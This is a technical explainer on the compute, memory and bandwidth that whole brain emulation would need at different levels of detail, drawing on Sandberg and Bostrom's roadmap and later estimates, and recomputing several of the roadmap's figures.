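# Compute and storage requirements of whole brain emulation at different levels of detail

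## What is a brain emulation, and what resources does running one use?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain. Its makers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run the software on a machine large enough to hold it. If it worked, the model would behave essentially as the original brain would have. Nobody has done this for a human brain. There is no map of a whole human brain at the level of single connections, and neuroscientists do not know how much detail such a model would need.

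Popular writing often calls the idea "uploading". Much of the technical discussion goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford and estimated the scanning, storage and computing that the project would take. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) revisited the subject for five species. At that time, work on the human brain consisted mostly of feasibility studies, which test whether a supercomputer can run a network with roughly as many neurons as a human brain. Statistical rules generate the wiring of these networks, so the studies simulate a network of human scale but do not emulate any particular person's brain.

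### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level functions of another machine. By their definition, an emulation mimics a system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description, while a simulation mimics its outward results.

They also give a formal version. The brain has state x(t) at time t and receives input I. A rule f produces the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g produces the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance, however it computes them. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

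Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions and write convincing new entries. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because it would contain whatever structure holds the memory in the original brain. Someone building an emulation therefore can't save resources by preserving only behaviour. A program that acts like the person may well be possible with fewer resources, but how many it would need is a separate question.

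Brains are noisy and people function regardless, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation's error only has to stay below the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something the person might equally have done. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because a chaotic system drifts away from any copy that starts in a slightly different state, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically.

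The resources needed are uncertain mostly because the "suitable level of description" is unknown. To emulate an old computer, a programmer reproduces the stored bits and the operations on them and ignores the currents in the transistors, because the logic does not depend on small variations in current. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid lacks it, so predicting its large-scale flow requires computing the small scales too. Brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has such a separation somewhere between its atoms and its large-scale activity. In an informal poll, most people at the 2007 workshop put it somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. That is weak evidence, and Zanichelli and colleagues still treated the question as open in 2025. They note that the roadmap's computing figures for a human brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations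 per second, depending on the level of detail required.

### The parts that cost something to compute

A neuron is a cell that holds a voltage across its membrane. When its inputs push the voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre to synapses, the points of contact with other cells. Each arrival of a spike at a synapse is called a synaptic event. It raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse.

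The spiking models that need the least compute treat the neuron as a point without shape. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, for instance, a neuron adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and it resets after each spike. The model tracks one changing number per neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond.

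Real neurons have branches, and the voltage far out on a branch can differ from the voltage at the cell body. To capture this, a modeller divides the neuron into short compartments, each with its own voltage, and computes the currents between neighbouring compartments. As a first approximation, each compartment takes as much computation as a whole point neuron running the same equations, so a neuron with a thousand compartments takes about a thousand times as much.

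Synapses also change strength with use, over periods from milliseconds to days. This is called plasticity, and long-term memory depends on it. Each form of plasticity in a model adds numbers to store at each synapse and computation to update them. Leaving plasticity out saves a lot of storage and computation, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the resulting mind would be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories.

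### How many neurons, synapses and spikes

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up a tenth of its volume. The cerebral cortex has 16 billion, and the rest of the brain has less than one billion. Researchers estimate these numbers by measuring the density of cells in samples and scaling up. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that no one can properly justify the usual figure and that the studies allow anything from 61 to 99 billion. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cortex, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In all three, the counts varied between people by 100% or more.

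Synapse counts are much less certain. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵). The most precise estimate, 164 trillion plus or minus 17%, covers only the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex. For the human cortex, *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives about 100 trillion spines, the small knobs on which many of its synapses sit. Modellers often calculate the number of synapses from volume instead. For example, *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes a constant density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre across the cortex and multiplies it by the volume of each area, so any error in the density causes a proportional error in the total.

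Estimates of the total number of synapses can be off by a factor of two because of how synapses are counted. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, then halves the product because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. This is correct if "synapses per neuron" includes both the contacts a neuron makes and those it receives. If it includes only the contacts a neuron receives, as many modellers use the phrase, the halved figure is too low.

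The cerebellum also has most of the brain's neurons but few of its synapses. The neocortical figures imply roughly 10,000 synapses per neuron. One model of the human cerebellum, built from anatomical data, has 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron. By these figures, leaving the cerebellum out of a whole-brain model would remove four fifths of the neurons but only a few per cent of the synapses.

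The number of synaptic events depends on firing rates. In recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, many from patients in clinical care, neurons often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at baseline, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. The whole-brain average is less certain than that range suggests, because the recordings leave out the cerebellum. Its Purkinje cells, which are large but comparatively few, fire at 20 to 100 spikes per second in animal studies.

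### The basic formula and a reference case

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. FLOP/s is the number of them per second, and a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ of them. In its simplest form the computing demand of any brain model is a product:

FLOP/s = entities × FLOP per update × updates per second

This formula can give very different answers for the brain, depending on the inputs. Among the older estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected, Robert Freitas in 1996 multiplied 10 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second to get 10¹⁴ bits per second. Ray Kurzweil in 1999 multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil's total is 200 times larger because he used ten times as many neurons and a rate twenty times as high. Published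 totals therefore often differ only because their inputs do. Using one fixed set of inputs as a reference case makes it possible to see the effect of changing a single assumption.

| Quantity | Reference case | Range in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons (point neurons) | 86 billion | 61 to 99 billion |
| Synapses (fixed strength) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Mean firing rate | 1 per second | 0.5 to 4 per second at baseline |
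| Time step | 0.1 ms | 0.1 to 1 ms |
| Storage per synapse | 25 bytes | 8 to 16 bytes in older estimates |

These values are on the low side. The synapse count is lower than the best estimate for the neocortex alone, and the model could not learn anything because its synapses are fixed. It is meant as a reference point for comparison, not as a sufficient emulation.

The 25 bytes are an assumption too. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 8 bytes per connection for a spiking network, half of them for the address. Four bytes can address only 4.3 billion neurons, so a real program would need a longer address or a local numbering scheme. John Fiala, who took part in the workshop, allowed 16 bytes, including labels for the synapse and both of its neurons. Using 25 bytes leaves room for a transmission delay, a more precise strength and the indexing that simulation software needs.

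For a network of point neurons the demand splits into two terms. Sandberg and Bostrom, following a review of simulators by Romain Brette and colleagues, write the cost of one simulated second as

c_U × N/Δt + c_P × N × F × p

where N is the number of neurons, Δt the time step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The cost of one neuron update is c_U, and c_P is the cost of one synaptic event.

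With time steps of 0.1 ms, 86 billion neurons need 8.6 × 10¹⁴ updates per second. The upper estimate for an integrate-and-fire neuron is 40 FLOP per millisecond, or 4 FLOP per update, so the neuron updates take about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Synaptic events add 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, assuming 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike per second and 10 FLOP per event, the allowance per entity that Sandberg and Bostrom use for spiking networks. Running the model in real time therefore takes about 4.4 petaFLOP/s.

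When each input is varied across its range, the synapse count changes the compute estimate most, even though neuron updates take more of the arithmetic in this case. Using 61 or 99 billion neurons, with the synapse total unchanged, shifts the estimate by less than a quarter. A firing rate of 4 per second raises it by about two thirds. Using 10¹⁵ synapses triples it and increases synapse storage tenfold. If synapses had dynamics of their own, and each of the 10¹⁴ needed 10 FLOP at every time step instead of only when a spike arrived, the emulation would need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, more than two thousand times the original estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues note that synapses often account for most of the compute, yet far less has been published on the compute needs of synapse models than on those of neuron models.

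### What can run out

Arithmetic is only one of the resources that can limit a run. The program has to sustain 4.4 petaFLOP/s, whereas manufacturers quote a machine's theoretical peak. A brain model can fall far short of that peak because the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. A machine that sustains a tenth of the required rate takes ten seconds to simulate one second, a real-time factor of 10. This slowdown is acceptable for some scientific purposes.

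Too little memory is harder to tolerate than too little computing speed. At 25 bytes each, 10¹⁴ synapses need 2.5 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes), while the neurons, even at 100 bytes each, would need less than 0.009 petabytes. El Capitan, a supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison, has a peak speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and just over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. The reference case would use about 0.25% of that peak speed and nearly half of the memory.

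An emulation also needs memory bandwidth, the rate at which processors can read and write stored data. Each synaptic event requires reading a synapse's 25-byte record, so 10¹⁴ events per second require 2.5 petabytes per second for the synapses alone. Spikes also have to travel over the interconnect, the network between the chips. The emulation produces 86 billion spikes per second, and each goes to about 1,160 synapses on average, which may be on hundreds of different chips. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, ahead of processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations at the scale of mammalian brains.

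Energy also limits which models can be run. Every operation uses energy, and so does moving data, which often travels much farther than the operation itself requires. Even if a machine meets all of a model's other requirements, running the model may take more power than the site can supply or than anyone is willing to pay for.

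## How much compute and memory does each level of detail need?

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted brain models into eleven levels of detail, adapting a scheme that John Fiala brought to the 2007 workshop. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of abstract modules, level 4 tracks spiking neurons, level 10 tracks single molecules and level 11 tracks their quantum states. They estimated memory and compute for levels 3 to 10, and called the results "quite debatable" order-of-magnitude figures. Two of the compute totals, both for levels that the workshop thought likely to suffice, do not follow from the inputs listed beside them.

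### Memory

Each memory figure is the number of stored items multiplied by the bytes each one takes. A terabyte (TB) is 10¹² bytes.

| Level | What the model stores | Items | Bytes each | Total (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | Connections between 10⁸ groups | 10¹³ | 5 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | Connections between 10¹¹ neurons | 10¹⁵ | 8 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10 variables in each of 10¹⁵ compartments | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 10,000 |
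| 6. Metabolites | 100 concentrations in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10¹⁸ | 1 | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteins | 1,000 concentrations per compartment | 10¹⁹ | 1 | 10⁷ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10 states for each of 1,000 proteins per compartment | 10²⁰ | 1 | 10⁸ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 100 states or locations for each of 1,000 substances per compartment | 10²¹ | 1 | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | Type, position, velocity and state of each molecule | 10²⁵ | 31 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

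Level 2, with 10⁵ brain regions and 10⁷ connections, would need only 30 megabytes of memory. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no compute figure for level 2, and no compute or memory figure for level 1. The difficulty at both levels is knowing what each region computes, which more hardware would not help with.

Level 5 needs only a quarter more memory than level 4 in this table, even though it adds the voltages, currents and ion channels of every branch, because the storage allowances differ. The level 4 figure includes an address for each connection. The level 5 figure allows each compartment ten one-byte variables and no address, although Sandberg and Bostrom write elsewhere that each compartment must store a list of its neighbours and its own local parameters. Keeping the level 4 connections as well would bring the total to 18,000 TB. With four bytes per variable as well, it would be 48,000 TB.

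Levels 9 and 10 need far more storage than the lower levels. Level 9 needs a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, and Level 10 would need about 19,000 times that total.

### Compute, and two totals that do not add up

The compute table multiplies entities by FLOP per entity and by steps per second. The last column below redoes the multiplication.

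| Level | Entities | FLOP per entity | Steps per second | Printed FLOP/s | Recomputed FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ per connection, 10¹⁵ per neuron |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ compartments | 1,000 "per ms" | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10²¹ as worded |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
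| 8 | 10²⁰ states | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | 10²¹ states or locations | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 10²⁵ molecules | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 10⁴³ |

At level 4, the total is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if every connection requires 10 FLOP at every step, and 10¹⁵ if only the neurons do. The printed 10¹⁸ matches neither. It would follow from 1 FLOP per connection per step, or from 10 FLOP at 100 steps per second, but the row contains neither of those values. The higher total is also pessimistic because it counts operations for inactive synapses. If a synapse needed 10 FLOP only when a spike arrived, at one spike per second, the row's other inputs would give about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Estimates for level 4 therefore span four orders of magnitude, depending on how one counts synaptic operations, and the familiar 10¹⁸ is near the top of that range.

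The level 5 row has a problem with one of its units. It lists 1,000 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment, so 10¹⁵ compartments need 10¹⁸ FLOP per millisecond, or 10²¹ per second. The figure of 10²² follows only if each compartment needs 1,000 FLOP per 0.1 ms time step.

The lower figure is probably the right one. In a comparison from 2004 that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, Eugene Izhikevich counted 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the standard description of how ion channels produce a spike. An appendix to the roadmap applies this count to 10¹⁵ compartments and prints 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is the work for one millisecond, so a full second takes 1.2 × 10²¹. (The memory total in the same appendix row is too large by a factor of 10¹¹.)

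The counting method changes again at level 6. Level 5 assumes 1,000 FLOP per step for a whole compartment with its ten variables, while level 6 and above assume 1,000 FLOP per step for every single concentration or state. Much of the thousandfold jump between levels 5 and 6 comes from this change, since level 5 would come to 10²³ if counted by variable, and level 6 would also come to 10²³ if counted by compartment. Whether a concentration needs 1,000 FLOP per step depends on the chemistry in the model.

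The corrections matter most for the gap between levels 4 and 5. In the printed totals, adding electrophysiology multiplies the compute by 10,000. With the corrected totals of 10¹⁹ and 10²¹, the factor is 100, and if synapses need computation only when a spike arrives, it is about 90,000. The printed totals therefore don't give a usable estimate of how much compute the extra detail needs, and the roadmap's forecasts of when each level becomes affordable have the same problem.

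The supercomputer El Capitan sustained 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on Linpack, a standard benchmark. That would be enough for the printed level 4 total. The per-connection total would need about six such machines, and level 5 would need between 570 and 5,700.

### Neurons with a few compartments

Most of the compute and memory needed at level 5 comes from giving each neuron 10,000 compartments, roughly one for each synapse. The number needed depends on how quickly a voltage change fades as it spreads along a branch. Modellers usually make compartments a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which the change fades substantially, so that the voltage differs by only about 5% between neighbouring compartments. Compartments can be 100 to 200 micrometres long on a long unbranched fibre, but they have to be 10 micrometres or shorter where a neuron branches heavily.

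Many purposes may not require that many compartments. According to a 2006 review by Herz and colleagues, which Sandberg and Bostrom cite, models with few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, with the possible exception of some nonlinear processing in the branches. Zanichelli and colleagues report a similar view, that two to five compartments are often enough to capture how the branches and the cell body interact. With five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, 10¹¹ neurons would need 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s before counting synapses, which is 2,000 times less than with 10,000 compartments. The number of compartments therefore affects the total far more than the tenfold ambiguity in the level 5 row does.

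A modeller can also reduce compute by simplifying the equations. By Izhikevich's count, the integrate-and-fire model needs 5 FLOP per millisecond and reproduces 3 of the features of real firing that he compared. His own two-variable model needs 13 FLOP and reproduces 21 features, and he puts the Hodgkin-Huxley model at 1,200 FLOP and 19 features. His model therefore needs about a hundredth of the compute of Hodgkin-Huxley, but it imitates the pattern of spikes without representing ion channels, so it can't show what happens when a drug or a neuromodulator alters them. The saving may also be smaller in practice, because Zanichelli and colleagues note that his model can need hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond when a simulation requires high accuracy.

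None of these counts includes synapses, which can add most of the computation. In 2006, Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons of six compartments each, joined by 11 billion synapses with three variables each, on a machine with a nominal capacity of 11.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom divide that capacity by the number of neurons to get 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron, but the run took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. Each simulated second therefore took about 3 billion FLOP of capacity per neuron, whereas six Hodgkin-Huxley compartments should need about 7 million. Some of the excess capacity was idle, but most of the load came from the synapses. Scaled up to 10¹⁵ synapses, the run implies a nominal capacity of about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for real-time simulation, which is comparable to the level 5 requirement even though each neuron has only six compartments.

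### The 2025 estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues based their own estimates on two kinds of model, one with point neurons and one with five compartments per neuron. They compare neuron models by the operations each needs per simulated millisecond and the number of variables it must update. For the mouse, they estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or around 0.1 petaFLOP/s and 1 to 2 TB for the whole brain.

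The upper figure is about what biophysical compartments would need. It allows 800 FLOP per millisecond for each of the five compartments, and they give a range of a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. The lower figure is more than seven times their highest estimate for an integrate-and-fire neuron alone, so the rest presumably goes to synapses.

A simple extrapolation suggests that 86 billion human neurons would need 26 to 340 petaFLOP/s of compute and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, assuming each needs as much of both as a mouse neuron.

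| Estimate for a human brain | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 |
| Point neurons, scaled from the mouse | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 |
| Five compartments, scaled from the mouse | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 |
| Roadmap level 4, recomputed | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ | 8 |
| Roadmap level 5, recomputed | 10²¹ | 10 to 48 |

The scaled memory figures are probably too low. A human cortical neuron has roughly 10,000 synapses, so 30 kilobytes per neuron would leave three bytes for each synapse. In the roadmap's level 4, a synapse's address alone takes more than that. At 25 bytes per synapse, the 164 trillion synapses of the neocortex would need 4.1 petabytes by themselves.

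This much compute also leaves little room for long-term plasticity, neuromodulators or glial cells. Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues write that models still largely omit neuromodulation. They also rate models on a scale from pure simulation to emulation. Models nearest to emulation have an accurate map of connections, neurons with compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulator systems and microsecond time resolution. A five-compartment model has only the compartments. Adding the other features would take more than 340 petaFLOP/s, but there is no good estimate of how much more.

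### Glia, electric fields, the body and its surroundings

Sandberg and Bostrom informally judged how likely an emulation was to need each of a list of complications. They thought it would very likely need synapses that adapt to repeated use, which adds one to three variables per synapse, as well as neuromodulators and ion channels nobody has discovered yet. They thought it only possible that an emulation would need glial cells. If glia do process information in fine detail, including them would raise memory requirements at least tenfold. Compute would rise much less, because glial signals change over seconds and the program could update them less often.

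They gave the same rating to the electric fields through which neurons may directly influence their neighbours. Tracking these fields would mean dividing the brain into about 1.4 × 10¹² cubes, each 10 micrometres wide, which would take only about 10 TB of memory. But they expected the computation to match that of a detailed compartment model of every neuron and glial cell. This seems high for so few cubes, but if the estimate is right, adding electric fields to a level 4 emulation would raise its compute requirement to that of level 5.

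An emulation also needs a body and something to perceive. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a complete body would need around 100 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10¹² FLOP/s), by scaling up a simulation of 30 arm muscles, which took 240 seconds per frame on a single processor, to about 600 muscles. A simulated environment convincing to all the senses would need several hundred teraFLOP/s more, mostly for vision. They called this a minuscule fraction of what the brain needs. That is true of the printed level 4 figure, of which 500 teraFLOP/s is 0.05%, but the same amount is more than a tenth of the reference case. Early tests could use a much cruder body and world, like those in a video game.

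### Which level would be enough?

In the workshop's informal poll, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that a first emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9, but that most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics.

Fiala argued that an emulation needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, while other participants put the minimum at level 5. The shape of a neuron affects when it fires. Unlike a point neuron, a neuron with branches can also combine inputs nonlinearly, so that parts of one cell behave like a small network.

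The case for simulating level 6 or deeper is based on chemistry. Fiala thought a full account of the brain's computation would have to include signalling molecules inside the cell, protein-level adaptation and the randomness of synaptic transmission. Around 200 chemical species are involved in changing the strength of synapses. But much of this chemistry may be parallel versions of a few basic functions, which make the synapse more reliable without changing what it computes. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a single strength per synapse was very likely too simple and that a handful of variables would cover most of what experimenters had observed. They were unsure whether a model must include the whole chain of reactions.

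In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who also attended the workshop, objected to the report's framing of the question. He complained that it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and neglected system identification, the task of working out what a component does from its inputs and outputs. His own guess, "strictly a hunch", was that an emulation would mix levels of detail. Spike timing might often be enough, as in Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, with more detail in places where, for example, the type of receptor matters. Koene thought it less likely that anyone would have to map every protein in a whole brain, but he expected researchers to study proteins thoroughly in representative samples to learn how what they can measure relates to a model's parameters.

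The detail needed to build an emulation can therefore differ from the detail needed to run it. If a scan records the size of a synapse but the running model stores only its strength, the finer measurement adds no compute or memory at run time. Work by Holler and colleagues gives some support for this, as they found that synapse size reliably predicts synaptic strength in one area of mouse cortex. But mixing levels of detail keeps compute low only if the detailed part is very small. Running 1% of the brain at level 5 would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, as much as running the whole brain at the highest reading of level 4.

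Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, doubt that any single level of detail is sufficient. When modellers merge the compartments of a neuron, the error grows gradually, and there is no established rule for where to stop. The paper also suggests that omitting many small molecular effects could add up to a noticeable change in a person. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny influence. One known case is the gene COMT, whose protein breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and affects working memory.

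The genetic evidence shows that molecules influence how well a brain works, but an emulation may not have to simulate them one by one. For example, the model might represent a person's version of COMT with a single parameter, the rate of dopamine removal. This shortcut fails if the rate changes with experience in ways that depend on the rest of the cell's chemistry. The mechanism is unknown for most of these genes, so it is unclear whether the shortcut would work for them.

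### What evidence could settle it

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building a small model at the highest possible resolution as a gold standard, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changes noticeably. An emulation can leave out any detail whose removal had no noticeable effect. Linssen and Koene propose comparing the emulated individual's skills as well as neural activity, then choosing the model that scores best within a given budget. They expect people to choose different models, since some would pay for small improvements that others would not notice.

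Quite different settings of a neuron model can produce the same spikes, so a good match with recorded activity is not sufficient evidence. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that stimulate or silence particular neurons and compare the response with the model's prediction. They recommend starting with roundworms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, where researchers can hope to collect the wiring, activity and molecular make-up of the same animal. Koene has reservations about the roundworm *C. elegans* because its 302 neurons do not spike and are so specialised that he likens them to 302 brain regions. He considers the fruit fly a better guide to mammals.

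Computing power is unlikely to limit such tests, at least down to level 5. By the roadmap's figures, simulating a neuron with 10,000 compartments takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so a patch of cortex with 10,000 neurons would need 0.1 petaFLOP/s, about as much as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a simpler simulation of a whole mouse brain. But researchers lack data to compare the models with. Recordings of structure and function from the same individual are very rare, and existing wiring maps mostly lack the molecular information that a level 5 or level 6 model would need.

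## How do the simulation method, time step and number format change the cost?

The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends partly on its equations and partly on how the programmer chooses to solve them, how often to update the neuron's state and how many bits to use for each number. These choices can change the amount of computation for the same neuron tenfold or more.

### Counting the operations in one update

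In its simplest form, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one equation. The new voltage is V + I + a − bV, where V is the old voltage, I is the input, and a and b are constants. Each time step takes one multiplication, three additions or subtractions, and one comparison with the threshold, for a total of five operations. The simulation therefore needs 5 operations per simulated millisecond with a 1 ms step and 50 with a 0.1 ms step.

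A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment has a voltage and three gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how far the sodium and potassium channels have opened. At each time step, the program uses the present voltage to compute an opening rate and a closing rate for each gate. Each of these six rates contains an exponential, and if an exponential counts as ten operations, computing the rates takes 82 operations. Updating the three gates takes 18 more. Computing the sodium, potassium and leak currents, adding the input and updating the voltage takes another 18. The total is 118 operations, about half of them from the exponentials.

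*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) rounds this to 120 and also gives counts for other models. It assumes the forward Euler method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the time step and adds the result to the old value. The paper uses a different time step for each model, but the last column below applies the same step to all of them.

| Model | Operations per step | Step (ms) | Operations per ms | Operations per ms at 0.1 ms steps |
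|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 | 13 | 130 |
| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 18 | 0.25 | 72 | 180 |
| Hindmarsh-Rose | 30 | 0.25 | 120 | 300 |
| Wilson | 45 | 0.25 | 180 | 450 |
| Morris-Lecar | 60 | 0.1 | 600 | 600 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Much of the difference in computation between the neuron models comes from their time steps. In Izhikevich's comparison, Hodgkin-Huxley needs 240 times as many operations as integrate-and-fire, but only 24 times as many when both use the same step. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) gives the same two ratios. Hodgkin-Huxley also needs about 90 times as many operations as Izhikevich's own model, but only about 9 times as many at equal steps.

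### Why later measurements disagree

Izhikevich chose time steps that he judged reasonably accurate. *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* (Skocik and Long, 2014) instead worked out the time step each model needs for an accurate solution. It found that integrate-and-fire needs the least computation and that the Izhikevich model needs about as much as the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

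*How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2017) measured processor time directly. Single neurons firing 70 to 120 times per second were simulated with three solution methods and time steps from 0.0001 to 1 ms, and every run was compared with a reference run of the same model at a very fine time step. In one test, the Izhikevich neuron should have fired 11 times in 100 ms. With 1 ms steps it fired 9, 4 or 13 times, depending on the method. With forward Euler at 0.1 ms it fired the right number of times, but the spike times matched the reference little better than chance.

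The Izhikevich model needs small time steps because of its reset. Its voltage rises sharply at the end of a spike, and the program cuts it off at a fixed peak and resets it. With a large time step, the voltage overshoots the peak by a varying amount, which causes an error in the model's second variable that the reset does not erase. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations produce the whole spike continuously, so they need no reset.

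Simulating 100 ms of activity at 70 spikes per second with each model's best-scoring settings took 0.0045 seconds of processor time for integrate-and-fire, 0.022 for Izhikevich and 0.031 for Hodgkin-Huxley. Hodgkin-Huxley took about 1.4 times as long as Izhikevich and 7 times as long as integrate-and-fire. All three used steps of 0.01 ms, but the Izhikevich model also needed a method that evaluates its equations four times per step.

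The later paper *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2020) goes further, saying that Hodgkin-Huxley needs little computation and the Izhikevich model needs the most of all. This ranking probably depends on the scoring method. The 2017 score divides a run's processor time by that of the same model's reference run, so a model with a slow reference run gets a low score. In seconds, Hodgkin-Huxley was still the slowest of the three models in 2017.

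These results suggest that Izhikevich's counts greatly overstate how much computation his model saves when spike times must be accurate. The test conditions were unfavorable to the model, though, because reset errors build up with every spike, and a neuron that fires once per second resets far less often than one that fires 70 times. His counts may still be reasonable for a network that only has to reproduce the right firing patterns.

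The Hodgkin-Huxley model also needs more computation. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues give no results for it with forward Euler at a 0.1 ms step, the combination behind the figure of 1,200 operations per millisecond. At 0.01 ms, the count is about 12,000. That would raise the total for the roadmap's level 5 back to roughly the 10²² FLOP/s printed in the roadmap, unless a better solver allows longer steps.

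### Updating only when a spike arrives

A clock-driven program updates every element at every time step. An event-driven program updates an element only when a spike reaches it, using one calculation to find how the element has changed since the last spike.

If a synapse has one decaying variable and receives one spike per second, a clock-driven program with 0.1 ms steps updates it 10,000 times per second, while an event-driven program updates it once. The event-driven update takes more computation because the program has to find the elapsed time and compute an exponential. If that takes 14 operations and a clock-driven update takes one multiplication, the event-driven method reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about 700. The factor falls to about seven at 100 spikes per second, and at around 700 spikes per second both methods do the same amount of arithmetic.

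Neurons save much less than synapses because they receive far more spikes. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* (2007), consider a neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second. On average a spike arrives every 0.1 ms, so an event-driven program updates the neuron as often as a clock-driven one with that step. It also has to keep a sorted queue of coming events and, in many models, recalculate when the neuron will next fire. The cost per simulated second is

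(c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

where c_S is the cost of predicting the next spike, c_Q is the cost of handling the queue, and the other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for point neurons. The time step has dropped out, but each event costs more than in a clock-driven program. In the reference case, with about 1,160 synapses per neuron, an event-driven program would make about a ninth as many neuron updates. The saving could be larger in the cerebellum, where most neurons have few synapses.

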